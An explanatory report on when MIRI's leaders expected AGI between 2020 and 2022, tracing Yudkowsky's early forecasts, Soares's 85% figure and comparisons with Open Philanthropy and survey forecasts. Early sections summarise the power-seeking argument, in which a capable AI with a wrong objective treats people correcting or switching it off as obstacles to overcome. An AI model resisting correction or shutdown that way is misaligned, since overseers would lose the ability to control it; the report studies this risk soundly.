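# When MIRI expected AGI to arrive, 2020–2022, and why

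## What was MIRI, and what is an AGI timeline?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California. Since the early 2000s it has worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system more capable than people to do what its makers intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work humans can. Between 2020 and 2022, MIRI's senior staff wrote that they expected AGI sooner than most forecasters did. They gave their estimates in essays, reviews, chat transcripts and bets, often mentioning a number in passing while arguing about something else. To interpret these estimates, readers need to know who made them and what event they referred to.

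### The organisation and its worry

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Yudkowsky decided he had been completely wrong about this, and the organisation turned to alignment around 2003.

By 2020 most of MIRI's research was not public. In 2017 it had begun a programme to find ways to build AI whose reasoning people could inspect and direct, without relying on ordinary machine learning. A few researchers also published mathematical work on how to model an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published in December 2020, the executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the 2017 programme had largely failed. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million that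 year. Its largest supporter by far was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation and a major funder of AI safety work, which gave $4.38 million. The people who argued most carefully against MIRI's dates also worked at Open Philanthropy.

MIRI feared that an AI could be dangerous without hating anyone. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the common core of the argument, which is that a system that plans towards an objective will usually do better at it with more power. If the objective is wrong and the system is very capable, the people trying to correct it become an obstacle. Soares used an analogy to explain why correction would be hard, which MIRI quotes in its index to the 2021 dialogues. He compared a plan that can hit a distant target in the real world to a laser that refocuses itself through fog and finds its way around mirrors. Switching the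 AI off or adjusting its goals is like adding more fog or another mirror, so the designers need a plan that overcomes every interference except theirs.

Yudkowsky also thought that one careful laboratory would not be enough. In a chat with invited guests in September 2021, he said that even if the first group to build AGI held back, somebody else would build it three months or two years later and kill everyone. A pivotal act is meant to prevent this. It is a single action, taken with the help of AI, that would stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys humanity. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, defines the term somewhat more broadly, as any good event that settles the matter or drastically improves the odds, including making some humans much smarter than any now alive. Curing cancer does not qualify, because it would leave the danger from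 AI unchanged.

### The people

Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger are the people from MIRI who appear repeatedly in this report. Bensinger works on communications, and he edited and posted the 2021 dialogues. Soares has since become president, and MIRI's *Team* page now lists Yudkowsky only as co-founder.

Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, wrote in 2016 that AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst there, wrote the "biological anchors" report, which uses estimates of the computation used by brains and evolution to forecast when such AI will arrive. She posted it as *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Joe Carlsmith, also a senior research analyst there, wrote the report on power-seeking AI mentioned above. Cotra and Carlsmith both warned readers not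 to treat their conclusions as Open Philanthropy's.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky's main opponent in the dialogues, worked for neither camp. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. In April 2021 he wrote in *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) that he was now working full-time on a new non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He was at ARC when he argued with Yudkowsky that autumn. He later advised the US government on AI testing, and in September 2026 he joined OpenAI's board, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

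The other participants in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* included Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford.

### What a timeline is

An AGI timeline is a person's expectation of when AGI will arrive. A full timeline is a probability distribution that assigns some probability to each year and some to AGI never arriving. The median is the year by which the person thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. People usually quote the median, but it doesn't show how widely the probability is spread around it.

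Suppose that at the end of 2021 two people, Ann and Ben, both give 2050 as their median. Here are their fuller answers, which are invented.

| Chance of AGI by the end of | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1% | 20% |
| 2035 | 10% | 35% |
| 2050 | 50% | 50% |
| 2070 | 90% | 60% |
| 2100 | 99% | 70% |

Ben thinks AGI within five years is twenty times as likely as Ann does. He also sees a 30% chance that it won't arrive this century, which Ann all but rules out. If Ben is right to worry about 2026, he should live quite differently from Ann, but you couldn't tell that from the date "2050" alone.

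Ann and Ben will also update differently if 2035 ends without AGI. Each has to remove the probability they gave to the years that have passed and scale up the rest to total 100%. Using linear interpolation between the table's rows, Ann's median moves only to about 2053, while Ben's moves to the early 2090s. A forecaster with a wide spread can therefore move their median decades later without changing their mind about how AI works.

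Real forecasts sometimes take this fuller form. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that her 2020 model had given roughly a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Her updated probabilities were 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The probability by 2036 had more than doubled, while the probability by 2050 had risen by about ten points.

A funder may care more about the early years of the distribution than about its middle. In the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan 2021), Cotra said the most important question for Open Philanthropy's decisions was whether there was a plausible case that transformative AI had a chance in the tens of percent of arriving within ten to twenty years. She also complained that people's views fell into two artificial clumps: those who expected human-level AI any day now because computers had nearly matched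 the brain, and those who thought deep learning would never get there and guessed seventy years. Given how little anyone knew, she thought each person's distribution should be much more spread out.

A median can also be taken across a group. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median answer was nine years and their mean was 14.6, with one person answering 52. Those figures show how much the researchers differed from one another, but not how unsure any one of them was.

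### AGI, transformative AI and APS systems

The forecasters compared their numbers freely, although the numbers were about different events.

AGI is the least precise of the terms. Cotra used it for a program that can do everything a human can do, as well as a human can. Carlsmith noted in a footnote that people used it for human-level performance, a human-like ability to learn, particular methods of building AI, and sometimes nothing more definite than "the big AI thing". A system that could learn any job but had not yet learned one would count as AGI if the term means a human-like ability to learn, but not if it means human-level performance.

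Open Philanthropy tried to forecast transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra made this measurable by defining it as economic growth ten times faster than today's, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. One general model could cause that growth, but so could a group of narrower ones with gaps in their abilities, so transformative AI could come without AGI. It could also come after AGI, since a system still in the laboratory would not yet have affected economic growth. Cotra's model estimates only when it becomes affordable to train a single transformative model, and she uses that date as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI.

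Carlsmith's forecast is about APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. An advanced system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking or political strategy. A planning system makes and carries out plans using a model of the world. A strategically aware system has a model that can represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, is a planning system, but its model covers only the game, so it is not strategically aware. Carlsmith deliberately set the bar below AGI, and he asked only whether building an APS system would be possible and financially feasible by 2070. He put the probability at about 65%.

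Soares answered in September 2021 with 85%, twenty points above Carlsmith's figure, but he was using a different definition of the AI in question. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) said that his own idea of an AI worth worrying about did not fit Carlsmith's definition cleanly, so he would use his own. He had in mind a system that could reason long and deeply enough to reach things like nanotechnology. Soares called this the broader concept, but Carlsmith thought it might be a very demanding one, a single system that could easily kill everyone. If Carlsmith read him correctly, they disagreed by more than the twenty points suggest, because Soares was giving the higher probability to the harder event. When MIRI reprinted the 85% at the head of Yudkowsky's September chat, an editor's bracket described it as the odds of AGI by 2070. That description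 is fair to Soares, who used the word AGI himself when he gave his reasons, but it leaves out his comparison with Carlsmith's definition.

### Arrival, takeoff and catastrophe

When AGI arrives is a separate question from takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Someone could consistently expect AGI in 2090 and a takeoff lasting a week, or AGI in 2030 and a takeoff lasting decades. Carlsmith separates out several other ideas that people include in "fast takeoff", such as a break with past trends, one group pulling far ahead of the rest, and AI systems speeding up AI research. For example, a takeoff can be fast in calendar time and still continue an existing trend.

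The questions are hard to separate in practice. On the "soft takeoff" view that MIRI's index attributes to Christiano, the essential technology already existed in 2021 in systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and its impact would grow gradually and predictably over the coming decades as people added computing power. On this view, there may be no single day on which AGI arrives. Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff" view gives anyone who holds it a reason not to name a date. It held that nobody yet knew how to build AGI or how far off it was, and that once somebody worked it out, the result would very quickly be able to save or destroy the world.

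The chance of catastrophe is also a separate estimate, and Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about it mostly because they expected different things to happen once such systems could be built. Carlsmith multiplied his 65% by his odds for the later steps of the argument and got about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to above 10% in May 2022. Soares multiplied 85% by 95% twice and got 77%. If Carlsmith had used Soares's 85% and kept his other numbers, his 5% would have been about 6.5%. Soares's 77% would have been about 59% with Carlsmith's 65%.

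Still, the date mattered to the risk, by Soares's own account. Most of his remaining hope of survival came from the possibility of having more time than he expected. When asked about AGI arriving only after 2070, he said the odds would be much better.

### Why the date mattered to MIRI

Alignment research needed time. In the December 2020 update, Soares described the field as "working under a deadline" and cited slow progress relative to that deadline as part of the reason for losing hope in MIRI's own programme. In the September 2021 chat, Yudkowsky treated the years remaining before AGI as a shared resource that AI researchers were using up, because each published result earned its author status but brought AGI nearer for everyone. He wanted laboratories such as DeepMind to let their researchers keep discoveries private without losing pay or promotion.

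Whether slower approaches were worth starting also depended on when AGI would arrive. By the time of the 2024 strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. That plan is reasonable if AGI is sixty years away, but close to useless if it is six years away. Cotra said that Open Philanthropy's priorities also depended on timelines. If there had been no plausible story for transformative AI within thirty years, she said, the organisation would have leaned towards work that takes a generation to produce results, such as educating high-school students, and would have talked much less about AI.

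### The main documents, 2020–2022

For the dialogues and Yudkowsky's essay, the dates below are the ones in MIRI's index. Some of the texts reached the public months later.

- 18 September 2020: Cotra posts the draft of her biological anchors report.
- 21 December 2020: MIRI publishes its strategy update.
- April 2021: Carlsmith completes his report on power-seeking AI.
- Early September 2021: Yudkowsky answers questions from anonymous guests in the chat that MIRI later publishes as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*.
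- 2–13 September 2021: Soares writes his comments on Carlsmith's report, and Carlsmith replies. MIRI's index recommends them as a good distillation of its leadership's views on timelines.
- 5 September to 27 November 2021: Yudkowsky debates Ngo, Christiano, Cotra, Shulman, Shah and others in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. The last transcripts came out at the end of February 2022, according to MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022).
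- 19 October 2021: Yudkowsky attacks Cotra's method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, an essay in the form of a fictional dialogue.
- 23 December 2021: Karnofsky defends the method in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*.
- February 2022: the blogger Scott Alexander reviews the dispute in *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work*.
- August 2022: Cotra publishes her two-year update, with earlier dates.

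## What did MIRI expect before 2020, and why did its dates move closer?

Around the turn of the century, Yudkowsky forecast that smarter-than-human AI would arrive in 2020, and he gave 2005 and 2010 as target years. All three years passed without it. He called its arrival the Singularity and expected it to come from a "seed AI", a program that would start out less capable than people and improve by redesigning itself.

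### Yudkowsky's early dates

On 1 September 1999 a member of a mailing list asked Yudkowsky where his figure of 2020 came from. He replied in *Re: Singularity?* (1999) that AI researchers would take until 2020 if he wasn't running things, and that he would like to have it done by 2005. The following month he posted a "hoped-for timeline", *The next 100 months* (1999), in which a Singularity Institute announces on 6 July 2007 that it is testing an AI. No such institute existed yet. He helped to found one the next year, and it was later renamed MIRI.

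Yudkowsky set early targets for AI because he expected that nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would otherwise arrive first and lead to a war that could wipe out humanity. His *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) estimated when each of several technologies would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. It put AI at 2020. It put the halfway point for nanotechnology at 2012, and then at 2010 or earlier after a run of reported breakthroughs and large investments, which was about ten years before AI. He therefore set the deadline for AI at 2010, with 2005 preferable, and added that this was "not the most likely date".

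In January 2001 the forecast itself moved closer. A correspondent, Jim Fehlinger, recalled that Yudkowsky's date had been 2035, then 2025, and was now 2008. In Yudkowsky's answer, *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001), he didn't dispute the sequence. He said the range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed ridiculously far beyond the expected date. He gave four reasons:

- He had stopped picturing a worldwide effort to build the seed AI, and believed he had worked out how to build it himself on a cluster of ordinary computers.
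- He had cut his estimate of the computing power needed by three or four orders of magnitude. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so he thought the brain needed its enormous parallelism mainly to do work that a fast chip could do one step at a time.
- Nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected, and cognitive science and commercial AI somewhat faster.
- He had stopped asking how absurd it was to think he would ever draw a pension, and started asking by when he had to act if he wanted to act before the Singularity.

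The last of these isn't evidence about AI. Someone who asks how soon they need to be ready will give an earlier year than someone with the same beliefs who asks when AGI will probably arrive. His mistaken belief that he knew how to build the program influenced his estimate the most.

Twenty years later Yudkowsky returned to these dates in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, his 2021 attack on Cotra's method. He recalled owning a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005" at a science fiction convention. He remembered being motivated by impatience, because people were dying for lack of superintelligence. He now thought his mistake was treating estimates of the brain's computing power as information about when AI would arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used such an estimate in 1988 to predict human-level AI around 2010, and the young Yudkowsky had proposed to beat that date. He wrote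 that the right response would have been "I don't know." He still defended his younger self a little, arguing that for all anyone knew in 1999, six years of hard work might have been enough.

He still made the argument about slow neurons in the 2021 essay, and illustrated it with the same example he had used in 2001, a spreadsheet, which a very slow computer would need huge parallelism to run. But he now used the argument only to show that a mind could run on less computation than a brain uses. He no longer thought he could use it to predict when anyone would build such a mind.

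One of his excuses was that it was unfair to fault a 1999 forecast for lacking a probability distribution, because almost nobody was using them then. This excuse is weaker than he made it sound, because *The Plan to Singularity* contains one for nanotechnology, with a 95% chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015. He knew how to express that kind of uncertainty, but he gave only a single year for AI. Critics have since counted these early dates against his forecasting record.

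### The April 2017 update

By 2017 MIRI was much more cautious than its founder had been at twenty-one. According to its *2017 Updates and Strategy*, published that April, MIRI's researchers had no consensus on timelines. Their combined estimate put "medium-to-high probability" on nobody having developed AGI by, for example, 2035, but on average they gave "moderately higher probability" to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier.

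MIRI published no percentages before or after the change. A rise in the probability of AGI by 2035 from 20% to 30% would fit the statement's wording, and so would a rise from 35% to 45%. The statement therefore gives the direction and rough size of the change, but no median year. The staff thought it quite possible that AGI would not arrive by 2035, so saying that MIRI "shortened its timelines in 2017" does not mean that it forecast AGI within ten years.

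MIRI listed four pieces of evidence and warned that the list was far from complete. AI research had become more exciting and better funded, which suggested that more of the most talented workers and students would go into it. AGI had also become a respectable goal. DeepMind, OpenAI and FAIR, Facebook's AI research group, were all openly pursuing it, and many researchers seemed more willing to think about general intelligence than they had been a few years before. This matters because a field can make great progress on abilities like translation or face recognition without anyone trying to combine them.

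The research groups associated with AGI were also showing clearer signs of profitability. MIRI didn't explain why that should bring AGI nearer, but the likely reason is that profits keep research going when enthusiasm fades. Earlier AI booms had ended in funding slumps known as AI winters. A laboratory that earns money, or whose parent company expects it to, is less likely to lose its funding in another slump.

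AlphaGo led MIRI's staff to lower their estimate of how many conceptual breakthroughs stood between the AI of 2017 and AI that could rival humans in other domains. Within a few months, fairly general algorithms and a great deal of computing power had gone from being unable to beat the weakest human professionals in standard play to dominating the strongest. This impressed the staff because they did not regard AlphaGo as a large conceptual advance. Existing techniques had met surprisingly few obstacles when scaled up to a task that is hard for humans and depends heavily on recognising patterns, which suggested that other tasks might not need big new ideas either.

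How much AlphaGo's success should change anyone's AGI forecast depends on how closely other intellectual work resembles Go. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practice against itself as much as its computing power allows. A scientist choosing what to investigate has none of these advantages. AlphaGo's success was good evidence that pattern recognition would need fewer breakthroughs than people had thought, but much weaker evidence about long-term planning or original research.

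### "There's no fire alarm"

In its annual appeal for donations that December, MIRI (2017) referred readers to the April update and Yudkowsky's October essay for an explanation of its "new views". MIRI gave no date for AGI in the appeal, but said it expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the period of greatest danger. In 2000, Yudkowsky had feared that nanotechnology would arrive first.

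Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) opens with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley ran in 1968. Students answered a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when they were coughing. A student alone reacted 75% of the time, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky concluded that people mostly hesitate because they're afraid of looking foolish. He pointed out that seeing smoke under a door tells you more about whether there is a fire than hearing an alarm does. But the alarm removes the fear of looking foolish, because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it.

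Yudkowsky was addressing people who thought AGI was too far away for useful safety work, and who therefore proposed, in effect, to wait for a clear signal. He argued that no such signal would come. By his account, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky's point was that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether the answer is fifty years away or two. He didn't claim that everything forecast to take fifty years will take two.

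Most experts are in a worse position to predict an invention than Wright or Fermi were. Its date depends on what the best-informed people know, while almost everyone else knows less and judges by their own sense of difficulty and their present tools. Yudkowsky asked how long ago a single graduate student of today could have done, in a week, anything the whole field could do with neural networks. The most common answer he got was five years. A researcher's struggle to get a network working this year is therefore not much of a guide to how hard the same task will be in ten years.

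Yudkowsky also doubted that the confident pessimists had any model of progress. At a conference, most of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50 to 60%, and within months a new result reached about 70%. The prediction held, but Yudkowsky thought that people who could rule things out ten years ahead should have had an answer ready for two years ahead.

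Yudkowsky also cited a survey of 352 machine learning researchers. Those asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 44 years, while those asked when all occupations would be fully automatable gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that people were giving estimates they had no way to make. Commenters on the essay suggested another explanation for part of the gap. The people asked about occupations had first given dates for a series of particular jobs, and may have felt obliged to give a later date for "all occupations" than for any of them.

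Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo might be an early sign of AGI. When Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, he wrote, people mostly learned that a computer could play chess well using methods good for little else. AlphaGo seemed to him to apply fairly general techniques to Go. But he said he didn't know whether a win at Go reliably comes ten years before AGI, and that nobody else did either. The researcher Katja Grace (2021) also read the essay as claiming that no future development will make it common knowledge that alarm is acceptable.

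This is a good argument against waiting, but it doesn't show that AGI is near, and Yudkowsky said he wasn't arguing that it was. Wright's and Fermi's doubts are memorable because the breakthroughs came soon afterward. A fair count would include everyone who said "fifty years" and was right, and Yudkowsky conceded that people had been saying it about AGI sixty years earlier. It would also include the enthusiasts who, like him, named a year that was too early.

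One commenter, Sarah, who thought AGI was probably farther away than he did, objected that his reasoning wasn't probabilistic enough, because an absence of evidence still counts for a little. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose you start with a 20% chance of AGI within ten years, and experts would say "it's far off" 95% of the time if it were far off and 80% of the time if it were near. Hearing them say it should lower your estimate to about 17%. If the experts were good at seeing AGI coming, and would say "far off" only 10% of the time when it was near, your estimate should fall below 3%. The Wright and Fermi stories are reasons to believe that real experts are more like the first group, so they can keep the estimate from falling far, but they can't raise it above 20%.

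Another commenter compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. Before every roll, including the last, you expect to need twenty more. This shows how an event can arrive without warning even when nobody has reasoned badly. But someone rolling a two-hundred-sided die would also get no warning. With one roll a year, the chance of a one within ten years is about 40% for the first die and about 5% for the second, and you can't tell from waiting which die you have.

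To tell them apart, you'd need evidence about the die, such as AlphaGo or the growth in funding. Yudkowsky wrote that enthusiasm and funding might rise further, and that people could then say timelines were shortening, though they still wouldn't know how much time was left. MIRI's staff had taken a similar approach earlier, in the April update, where they said which way their estimates had moved and mentioned a year only as an example.

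## What dates and probabilities did MIRI staff give between 2020 and 2022?

In September 2021, Soares gave an 85% probability that the kind of AI that worried him would arrive by 2070, the clearest number anyone at MIRI published in these years. Yudkowsky, whose views were better known, mostly avoided attaching probabilities to years. He came closest to giving a median when he admitted that he behaved as though his fell "well before 2050". Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute over Cotra's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* in February 2022, and wrote that Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than she did but "doesn't offer many numbers". The one number Alexander mentioned came from an older bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, in which Yudkowsky had offered, not entirely seriously, even odds on 2030.

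### The statements

Most statements in the table date from autumn 2021. Soares made his in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Yudkowsky made one in the chat that MIRI published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, and several in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where a character called Eliezer speaks for him. He posted the last statement in the table on Twitter two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

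| Date | Speaker | Event | Number or wording | Hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2020 | Soares | AGI | MIRI's research was moving too slowly, given "how far off AGI may be" | No year or probability |
| Early September 2021 | Yudkowsky | AGI, in a world much like the present one | He doesn't "have very long timelines" | A passing remark with no number |
| 2–13 September 2021 | Soares | AI that can reason long and deeply enough to reach things like nanotechnology, by 2070 | 85% | "Very quick-and-dirty", and perhaps too low |
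| 2–13 September 2021 | Soares | Hearing that some group is on the brink of AGI | Maybe not for 10 or 20 years, but "it could also be 2" | He knew of no project that close |
| 19 October 2021 (published 1 December) | Yudkowsky | AGI | His behaviour implies a median "well before 2050" | He hadn't tried to produce a median year |
| Same essay | Yudkowsky | The end of the world, if a method as inefficient as gradient descent causes it | Probably "before say 2040(???)" | Conditional, with three question marks |
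| Same essay | Yudkowsky | The end of the world, if deep learning is still the leading method | Before 2030 | Conditional |
| Same essay | Yudkowsky | AGI, compared with Open Philanthropy's forecast | Its distributions "happen to be too long" | He didn't say by how much |
| 2 December 2022 | Yudkowsky | AGI, and the survival of a child conceived that day | AGI "takes surprisingly long from here"; the child "may have a fair chance" of reaching kindergarten | "I could be wrong"; "my guess" |

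All the dates and probabilities in the table come from MIRI's two leading figures. In its December 2020 update, MIRI also described research by Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy and Evan Hubinger, but it gave no AGI date for any of them. The two leaders' colleagues may have disagreed with them; in the staff poll of autumn 2023, one answer was as high as 52 years.

Soares thought that the three probabilities he had multiplied to get a 77% chance of catastrophe were, as a group, a bit too low. He suspected that he had committed the multi-stage fallacy, which is splitting a prediction into steps and underrating each one, so that the product is too small. He also thought catastrophe could happen in ways that didn't quite fit the three steps. Both are reasons to raise the 77%, but he might still have kept the 85%. He separately said that his probability of AGI within 49 years was above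 80%, so he meant the 85%.

MIRI put Soares's 85% at the head of Yudkowsky's chat because the participants had said so little about timelines, but Yudkowsky never said that he shared it. Most of the time spans he mentioned in the chat start at the first AGI. In the future he described, DeepMind builds it first, somebody else follows within another year, and two years later the technology is reaching Facebook's researchers, hobbyists and rival intelligence agencies. His hints about when the first AGI would arrive were comparative. He told an anonymous guest that the guest probably had longer timelines than he did, and he asked Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who hoped to make AI safe through mathematical proof, if he was imagining AGI built 70 years later by completely different methods. Yudkowsky evidently expected AGI sooner than that, as did most of the people he was arguing with.

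### The dates in Yudkowsky's 2021 essay

In the 2040 remark, Yudkowsky guessed that if gradient descent produced the AI that ended the world, this would happen before about 2040. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. He thought this was an inefficient way to build a mind and that researchers would eventually find a better one, so if gradient descent ended the world, it would have done so before they found it. The remark doesn't give the chance of AGI by 2040. That also depends on how likely he thought it was that gradient descent would be the method, which he didn't say, and on the chance of AGI arriving by then through some other method.

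Elsewhere in the essay he gave an earlier year for nearly the same condition. He wrote that if deep learning was still the leading method when the world ended, it would be because Vernor Vinge had been right and the world had ended before 2030. Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician, had said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Deep learning relies on gradient descent, so it's hard to see why Yudkowsky would pair one condition with 2030 and the other with 2040. Most likely he was illustrating an argument and didn't mean either year very exactly.

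"Well before 2050" is a better guide because it's about AGI in general and has no condition attached. Readers have since put the implied median anywhere from 2029 to 2045, some by combining the essay with Yudkowsky's later writing. He also said he tried to push his expectations a little later because he had noticed that time seemed to run slower than he guessed, so the median his behaviour implied may already have included an adjustment for his tendency to predict things too early.

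### What he wrote in 2022

Yudkowsky's two best-known essays of 2022 give no year for AGI. In *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, from April, he argued that people should try to improve humanity's odds of survival even if they expect to fail. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, from June, he listed reasons to expect alignment to fail. He wrote there that five other developers would be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one could, but not when the leading one would reach that point. Neither essay's main argument depends on AGI arriving soon.

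In his December tweet, Yudkowsky guessed that scaling up ChatGPT wouldn't be enough to produce AGI and that AGI would take surprisingly long. He added that parents conceiving that day might have a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten, which such a child would start in autumn 2028 or 2029. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* later compared him to Paul Ehrlich, who in 1968 predicted mass famine, and wrote that Yudkowsky had "declared" that these children had "only" a fair chance. The article added the word "only" and left out his guess that AGI was further away than it looked that week, which makes the tweet read as a prophecy of doom. The tweet was still very gloomy, because "surprisingly long" apparently meant something like six years.

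### Turning 85% by 2070 into a median

Most forecasters gave a median date, while Soares and Carlsmith gave a probability by 2070. Converting one into the other requires an assumption about how the probability is spread over the years. The simplest is that AGI, if it hasn't already arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year.

If that yearly chance is *p*, the chance of no AGI in the 49 years from 2021 to 2070 is (1 − *p*)^49. Soares put that chance at 15%, which makes *p* about 3.8%. At that rate, the chance of no AGI falls to half after about 18 years, so the median is near 2039. Carlsmith's 65% chance of AGI by 2070 gives a *p* of about 2.1% and a median near 2053.

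Neither man gave these medians, and the constant rate is only an illustration. If the yearly chance instead started near zero in 2021 and rose linearly because AI research was getting steadily closer to its goal, the same answers for 2070 would imply later medians.

| | Soares (85% by 2070) | Carlsmith (65% by 2070) |
|---|---|---|
| Median, constant yearly chance | 2039 | 2053 |
| Chance by 2030, constant yearly chance | 29% | 18% |
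| Median, rising yearly chance | 2051 | 2061 |
| Chance by 2030, rising yearly chance | 6% | 3% |

Under the second assumption, Soares's median is twelve years later, almost the same as Cotra's was, although he still gives 85%. So we can't conclude from his best-known number that he expected AGI earlier than she did.

Soares said he wouldn't be all that shocked to hear from a group on the brink of AGI in two years. With a constant yearly chance, the probability of AGI within two years is about 7%, and with the rising one it is about 0.3%. Someone who gave it 0.3% ought to have been shocked. His own view was therefore probably closer to the constant rate, with a median around 2040, though one informal sentence is weak evidence for this.

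Assuming a constant rate can also put the median too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed the same report as Soares, gave 77% by 2070, which converts to a median of about 2044. His stated median was 2030, so he put half of his probability before 2030 and only about 27% in the following forty years. Ben's answers in the invented example follow the same pattern.

We can apply the same arithmetic to Yudkowsky's tweet if we assume that AGI would kill everyone at once and that nothing else would kill the child. At Soares's constant 3.8% a year, a child conceived in December 2022 has about an 80% chance of reaching kindergarten in autumn 2028, which could be called a fair chance. If Yudkowsky meant 50%, the yearly chance of AGI would be about 11%, three times as high. We can't tell from the tweet which he meant, so we can't conclude from it that his timelines had shortened since the 2021 essay.

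### How other forecasters compared

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's 2020 report put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra later recalled the median as roughly 2050 and said the results had been close to her all-things-considered view. Her report also gave a median of about 2040 on aggressive assumptions and about 2090 on conservative ones.

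Karnofsky was more cautious, giving more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. A contributor later copied the passage containing these figures into *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020). *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* found his estimate consistent with the technical reports behind it. But it said the estimate might be too low for AI that could automate science and technology, since such AI might arrive before the wider transformation that those reports forecast. It said he should explain why this didn't matter much.

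The forecasting thread is from LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded and the one where he had the most influence. In August 2020 its users posted their probability distributions for human-level AGI. A combination weighted by votes had its median in June 2047, only a few years earlier than Cotra's. Individual answers varied widely. One person gave a 52% chance that AGI would never arrive, most likely because humanity would go extinct first. A specialist in computing hardware thought AGI was physically impossible on ordinary computers and would come from quantum computers in the mid-2030s or not at all.

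Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, asked about a single system that could see, talk, act and reason. The system would have to pass specific tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person. This is an easier target than Carlsmith's because a system could pass without outperforming the best scientists or strategists, so Metaculus dates should be earlier for that reason alone. One contributor to the LessWrong thread thought that if existing methods could scale to AGI, it had a 50% chance of arriving between 2028 and 2045. He noted that his overall forecast was much more spread out and further from what Metaculus users expected.

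Machine learning researchers gave later dates. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported that their combined survey forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059, assuming no major disruption to scientific work. That was only two years earlier than the 2061 date from the 2016 survey, despite the progress made in between, including GPT-3. AI Impacts warned that the 2059 figure left out answers to a similar question about automating all jobs, which had produced much later dates in 2016.

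The next table compares these forecasts. Where a forecaster gave no figure for 2070, the last column contains a straight-line estimate from their figures for the two nearest years. These estimates are probably slightly too low, because such probability curves tend to flatten over time.

| Forecaster | Event | Median | Chance by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, 2021 | His own concept of dangerous AI | Not given | 85% |
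| Yudkowsky, 2021 | AGI | "Well before 2050" | Not given |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | APS systems are possible and affordable | Not given | 65% |
| Eleven other reviewers of Carlsmith | The same | Mostly not given | 65% (middle answer) |
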